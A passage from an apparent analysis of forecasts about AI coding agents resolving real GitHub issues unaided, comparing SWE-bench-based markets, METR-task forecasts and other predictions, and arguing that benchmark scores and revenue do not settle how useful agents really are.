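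A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time would pass such a test half the time. Grugett's standard also allowed human feedback, so even a clear "yes" wouldn't show that agents could resolve issues alone.

### Whether anyone has forecast the full question

No published forecast seems to ask whether agents will resolve most real GitHub issues, including multi-day ones, without human help. The closest ones each leave something out:

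- Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028* rules out help, but covers only old issues from 12 Python projects. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a system would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. That came true, but most of those tasks are short.
- The Forecasting Research Institute asked about 80% success on eight-hour tasks, but these are METR's tasks rather than issues, and no maintainer reviews the result.
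- Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026, AIs will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take people years. It limits this to tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It expects the length of task that AIs complete 90% of the time to be hours or days.
- The AI Futures Project forecasts its automated coder, which is a much higher bar than resolving most issues.

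People can also forecast a score accurately without knowing how useful agents will be. Manifold's market on 95% describes that score as close to or better than a strong engineer's everyday bug fixing. Fable 5 reached 95% in June, but its successor, Fable 5.1, failed most of its attempts on Real-SWE's company tasks, which are probably harder than everyday bug fixes.

At least one measure of real use, revenue, exceeded its forecast. The AI 2025 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. But customers may be paying for help with their work rather than for finished fixes.

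To make the forecast checkable, a forecaster could name a date when AI systems will resolve most of a random sample of new GitHub issues, and make a separate forecast for issues that take several days.
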